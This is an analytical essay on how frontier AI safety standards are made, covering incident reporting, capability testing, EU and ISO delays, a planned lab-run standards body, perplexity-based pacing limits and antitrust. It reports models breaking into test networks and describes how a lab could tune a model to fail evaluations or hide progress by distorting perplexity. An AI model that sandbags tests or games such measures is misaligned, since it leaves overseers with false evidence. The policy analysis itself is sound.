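Incident reporting is most like a file format, because a committee can agree on fields and deadlines without resolving any scientific question. It is also where OpenAI has been most specific. Lehane (2026) sets out the company's policy positions in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wants companies to promptly notify the victim in writing when a model under development or evaluation bypasses another organisation's security without permission and accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or information. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test.

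Capability tests are much harder than provenance checks. When two validators compare the flood photo with its hash, there is one right answer, but a failed capability test shows only that the model did not succeed on that occasion. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 5% of attempts, and testers try 20 times. The chance that it fails every time is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the testers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability. An attacker who ran it 100 times would have a 99.4% chance of getting in at least once.

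More attempts would reduce that error but not the others. Users may find better prompts or tools than the testers did, and someone who stole the model could train it further. Outside testers also have to consider whether the lab has adjusted the model to fail their test while keeping the ability it measures.

Thresholds are hard to set for a different reason. Even if the model's success rate were measured perfectly, whether 5% is acceptable would still depend on how much risk people are willing to bear and who bears it.

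### Eight months of testing in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network, unaided, in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The designers had hardened that network and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

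Those two results came about eight months apart. ISO gives a project 36 months before cancelling it, so at that rate models could outgrow four successive "hardest" tests before one standard reached its deadline. This is one institute's experience in one field, and other abilities may advance more slowly.

The December result came from a test in which the models' safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Comparing it with other tests requires knowing these conditions. A standard that named the April network as the official test would have been nearly useless by December, but one that required testers to report the number of runs, the starting access, the state of the safeguards and the presence of defenders would apply just as well to the next network.

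### What the formal bodies have produced

Companies that follow "harmonised" standards are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

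That October, CEN and CENELEC tried to recover some time by letting the late drafts go to publication straight after a successful vote at the enquiry stage, without the usual final vote. They also asked a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. The National Law Review reported that the EU's Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028.

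JTC 21's late standards mostly concern AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, rather than frontier safety. They are relevant here because they took so long, even though their subjects are arguably better understood than whether a model could escape its developers' control.

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, dates from 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and auditing itself. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Certification is evidence of orderly management, but the standard doesn't set a level of hacking ability at which a model needs stronger protection, so two certified labs could set very different limits.

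NIST, the US government's measurement institute, has tried to shorten the start of the standards process with "zero drafts". Standards committees often spend their first months agreeing on an outline. In 2025 NIST began to collect comments, write a fairly complete text itself and offer it to a standards organisation as a starting point. Its first topics included the testing of AI systems and the documentation of models and data. C2PA took a similar approach with ISO, except that NIST expects the receiving committee to rework the draft. A zero draft can save drafting time, but the committee's members still have to agree.

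NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements. On 5 May 2026 the Trump administration announced new agreements giving CAISI pre-release access to several developers' frontier models. According to the consultancy EY, a later executive order formalised such reviews, after the administration shelved an earlier draft because White House officials and companies feared it would hinder innovation.

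Testing by agreement can begin as soon as a model exists, so it avoids the standards committees' timing problem. But CAISI and the British institute could test the same model with different numbers of runs or different starting access and reach different conclusions. Unless they agree on a method, a lab could quote whichever result it preferred.

### Europe's faster substitute

For general-purpose models, the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts started writing the code in autumn 2024, published three drafts, and finished it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late but 23 days before the legal duties took effect. The code took around nine months to write. When it was finished, JTC 21 had been working on the Commission's request for more than two years.

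The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models and deals with all five matters listed above. Signatories must test for four dangers: help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must describe their safeguards, give the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, with exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. They must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

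The chapter is weakest on thresholds, because each signatory defines its own risk levels and decides what it will accept, though it has to explain its reasons. One lab might add safeguards when a model can help an amateur hacker, while another might wait until a model can defeat a professional security team. Both could comply, and the AI Office would receive two reports in the same form that mean different things, much as two apps can show different things for the same photo.

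Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The law's duties still apply to Meta, but the company has to show in another way that it meets them.

### The labs plan their own authority

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, shares safety research and publishes guidance but does not certify models. In 2026 three of its founders began planning something stronger.

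Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested on 14 July that the United States should lead a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Chinese finance site 金融界 traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 and would do so without government oversight.

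The three labs originally wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, and officials told the labs to agree among themselves first. These details come from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

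The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support outside testing before release, write rules for incident reports, turn the labs' voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some of them thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests, but nobody had worked out how the two would divide the testing.

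The pool of experts is small. People discussed for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The organisers may not have approached everyone on the list.

李 also reports a dispute over who would have to take part. Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to face the first round of evaluations. Some in the industry feared SAFA would become a barrier to smaller competitors, especially open-model developers, who might have little say in rules that later applied to them.

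The comparison with FINRA leaves out the source of FINRA's power. American law requires most brokers to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Without such a law, a lab could leave SAFA if it disliked a finding.

The government has offered a lighter arrangement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the administration's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The document is one page long and, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, asks for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside assessments and independent board-level supervision. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's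 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Unlike SAFA's founders, the accord's signatories include two companies whose leaders had resisted new rules. But the one-page accord has little room to define a test or an auditor's qualifications, so the companies still have to agree on those.

### A yardstick called perplexity

Regulators first measured frontier models by training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training compute is easy to define, but it has become a worse guide to ability. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that the same amount of compute yields different gains depending on the kind of training. It says reasoning training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, probably yields more per calculation than the earlier stage.

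On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggesting that labs compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He had argued in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

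Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has N tokens, then:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so it was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower score is better. Labs measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

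Pretraining loss has advantages as a measure of AI progress. Models have exhausted many benchmarks, but Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has held up well. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores for 13 models, although doing so helped competitors see where the company stood. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Labs need this kind of measurement to notice a sudden acceleration.

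On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, loosen those limits as safety methods improve, and pass each one only after showing that enough safeguards are in place. They argued that without a common rule, cautious labs fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their claim that OpenAI had paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". She adds that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

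Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and agreed that the labs must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, without human oversight. But he wrote that a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete set of pacing rules would need to make up for. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned, among other things, that a limit would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning and that they could meanwhile find better ways to train models.

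### How much a limit would miss

The evidence supports Kaplan's complaint that perplexity leaves too much out. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, according to Lorica. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little on OpenAI's chart. If the labs had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to GPT-5.2.

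A perplexity limit adopted now would probably constrain the labs more, because OpenAI's recent gains have shown up strongly in perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much by comparing open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that rate applied to the leading labs, a year under a perplexity limit would still bring about six months' worth of progress, with a range of four to nine months. Ivanov is unsure that it would apply, particularly once a limit gave labs a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

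Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Those AI researchers could then build smarter systems despite a limit on pre-training perplexity.

Kaplan's objection concerns incentives as well as incomplete coverage. A limit on one kind of training makes the other kind more attractive, and reinforcement learning has alignment problems too. Larsen and colleagues accept that the coverage is incomplete, but argue that any real pacing standard could later add limits on other training and that the benefit probably outweighs the distorted incentives.

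### How a lab could game it

As Larsen and colleagues point out, a model that never outputs the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. The model gives that token zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would spot this at once, but they could miss a smaller effect.

A company could train its model to assign a probability of one in a million, instead of one in four, to 1% of the tokens in the test text. This would raise the model's log-perplexity by 0.01 × (ln 0.25 − ln 0.000001), or about 0.12. If OpenAI's scores use natural logarithms per token, that would hide more than nine months of progress at its 2026 rate. The company could later retrain the model to predict those tokens well again.

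Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data and to run extra training that tries to bring out hidden abilities. They admit that some cases would be hard to judge. For example, a company might have an honest reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once, which could worsen the model's perplexity.

Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters. One splits them into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits them into 200 tokens, so the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer predictions and its perplexity is about 5.7. Scoring each model per character instead of per token would remove that difference, but not differences caused by training data. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which outsiders cannot check. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could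 fairly easily make a shared test text. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a lab that trained on it would get a misleadingly good score.

Labs would also keep discovering better training methods under a limit, and could apply them all at once if the limit ended or they broke it. Larsen and colleagues call this buildup of unused methods an overhang and would like limits on algorithmic research too. They still support the simpler limit because they think the delay would provide useful time and a careful regulator could lift the limit gradually.

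Kaplan is right that perplexity would be a poor limit by itself, but Pachocki had already listed several of its weaknesses and proposed to combine it with "other measurements", so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. Constantin noticed the larger problem, which is that neither man's company can act as the neutral party that writes the test text, inspects the training code and decides whether a rival cheated. A standards body could do those jobs, but SAFA does not exist yet.

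Kaplan replied to Pachocki's post with Anthropic's data after only 12 days. But nothing obliges other labs to follow, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult it is to get all the frontier developers to agree.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

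American courts are harshest on competitors who fix prices or restrict output. They usually judge a technical standard by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. An agreement among labs to run the same hacking test before release looks like a technical standard, but an agreement not to train a model below a certain perplexity limits the quality of what the labs sell, which is closer to the subscribers' complaint. Kaplan says that under Pachocki's plan, labs individually adopt common limits. Separate promises are easier to defend than a contract, but a court could still ask whether together they amounted to one.

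The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, a 2004 US law, reduces antitrust risk for standards bodies, though not for the companies that take part in them. Courts must weigh a standard's benefits, and a body that notifies the government in advance faces actual rather than triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open and balanced procedures, consensus and a right of appeal. The formal bodies' slow procedures therefore have legal as well as political value, and a SAFA with three founders and no outside voters might not qualify.

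Supporters of an antitrust exemption can argue that labs need to share sensitive findings about dangerous abilities and should not have to consult a lawyer about each one. Opponents can reply that an exemption could let the largest companies decide how fast everyone else may move. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could at least assure labs that shared tests and incident reports are legally safe, and leave limits on training to legislators.

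### Speed, legitimacy and lock-in

Critics who find formal standards too slow have their best evidence in Europe. JTC 21's delays left companies without guidance, and legislators then postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to support. When a law depends on a late standard, the companies it regulates benefit from continued disagreement on the committee.

The case for slow procedures is strongest for thresholds, because a limit on a model's hacking ability affects how much risk hospitals and power companies bear, and they are not represented in SAFA. ISO gives each member country a vote, and the IEEE caps the share of a ballot that any one interest can hold. But these rules guarantee only the chance to take part. Few countries are likely to have many people who have run a frontier capability test, so many national votes might rest on the advice of the same small group. Slow procedures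 aren't necessarily transparent either. ISO has not published the vote on Content Credentials or its reason for putting the project on hold.

Specialists could write the test methods and revise them every few months, while a slower and more public process decides how much risk is acceptable. The EU's code did the first part reasonably well but let each company decide how much risk to accept.

OpenAI's stated position is similar in one respect. Lehane wants Congress to pass mandatory requirements based on what models can do, supplemented by industry standards. He argues that a public framework would reduce the concentration of power, because labs now largely set their own rules. He also endorsed two California bills, one to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks and another to register AI auditors and require their independence. The company would still have much influence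 over the methods. By 4 December none of the three major frontier AI proposals in Congress had become law, according to the newsletter Transformer.

When a law leaves the method to a code that can be revised, whoever revises the code gains some of the power to decide what the law requires. A committee can tighten a test after a bad incident, but it can also weaken one that a popular model is about to fail. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting the committee tighten the code at once but requiring public consultation before it loosens the code. They would need to define "loosen" carefully, since replacing one test with another can make the code stricter in some ways and looser in others.

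Early standards can also preserve weak practices. C2PA made revocation checks optional, and certified validators went on accepting signatures made with certificates that Nikon had revoked. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stayed in European law after reasoning training had made compute a worse guide to a model's capabilities. For frontier models, a law might accept an ISO management certificate or a passed hacking test as sufficient proof of safety, which would give labs little reason to do more.

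Technical lock-in should be milder for frontier AI than for cameras. Camera makers have to persuade millions of owners to install new firmware, while a handful of labs could switch to a new test within weeks. This supports Larsen and colleagues' view that an imperfect limit is worth adopting because the labs can amend it. However, that approach works only if somebody has both the authority and the incentive to amend the limit.

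An expiry date would provide some of that incentive. A test method could lapse after 12 months unless its authors renewed it, with the strictest safeguards applying in the meantime, so the labs would want the work finished. But anyone able to block the renewal, such as a lab with a seat on the committee, could use the deadline to delay a competitor's release.
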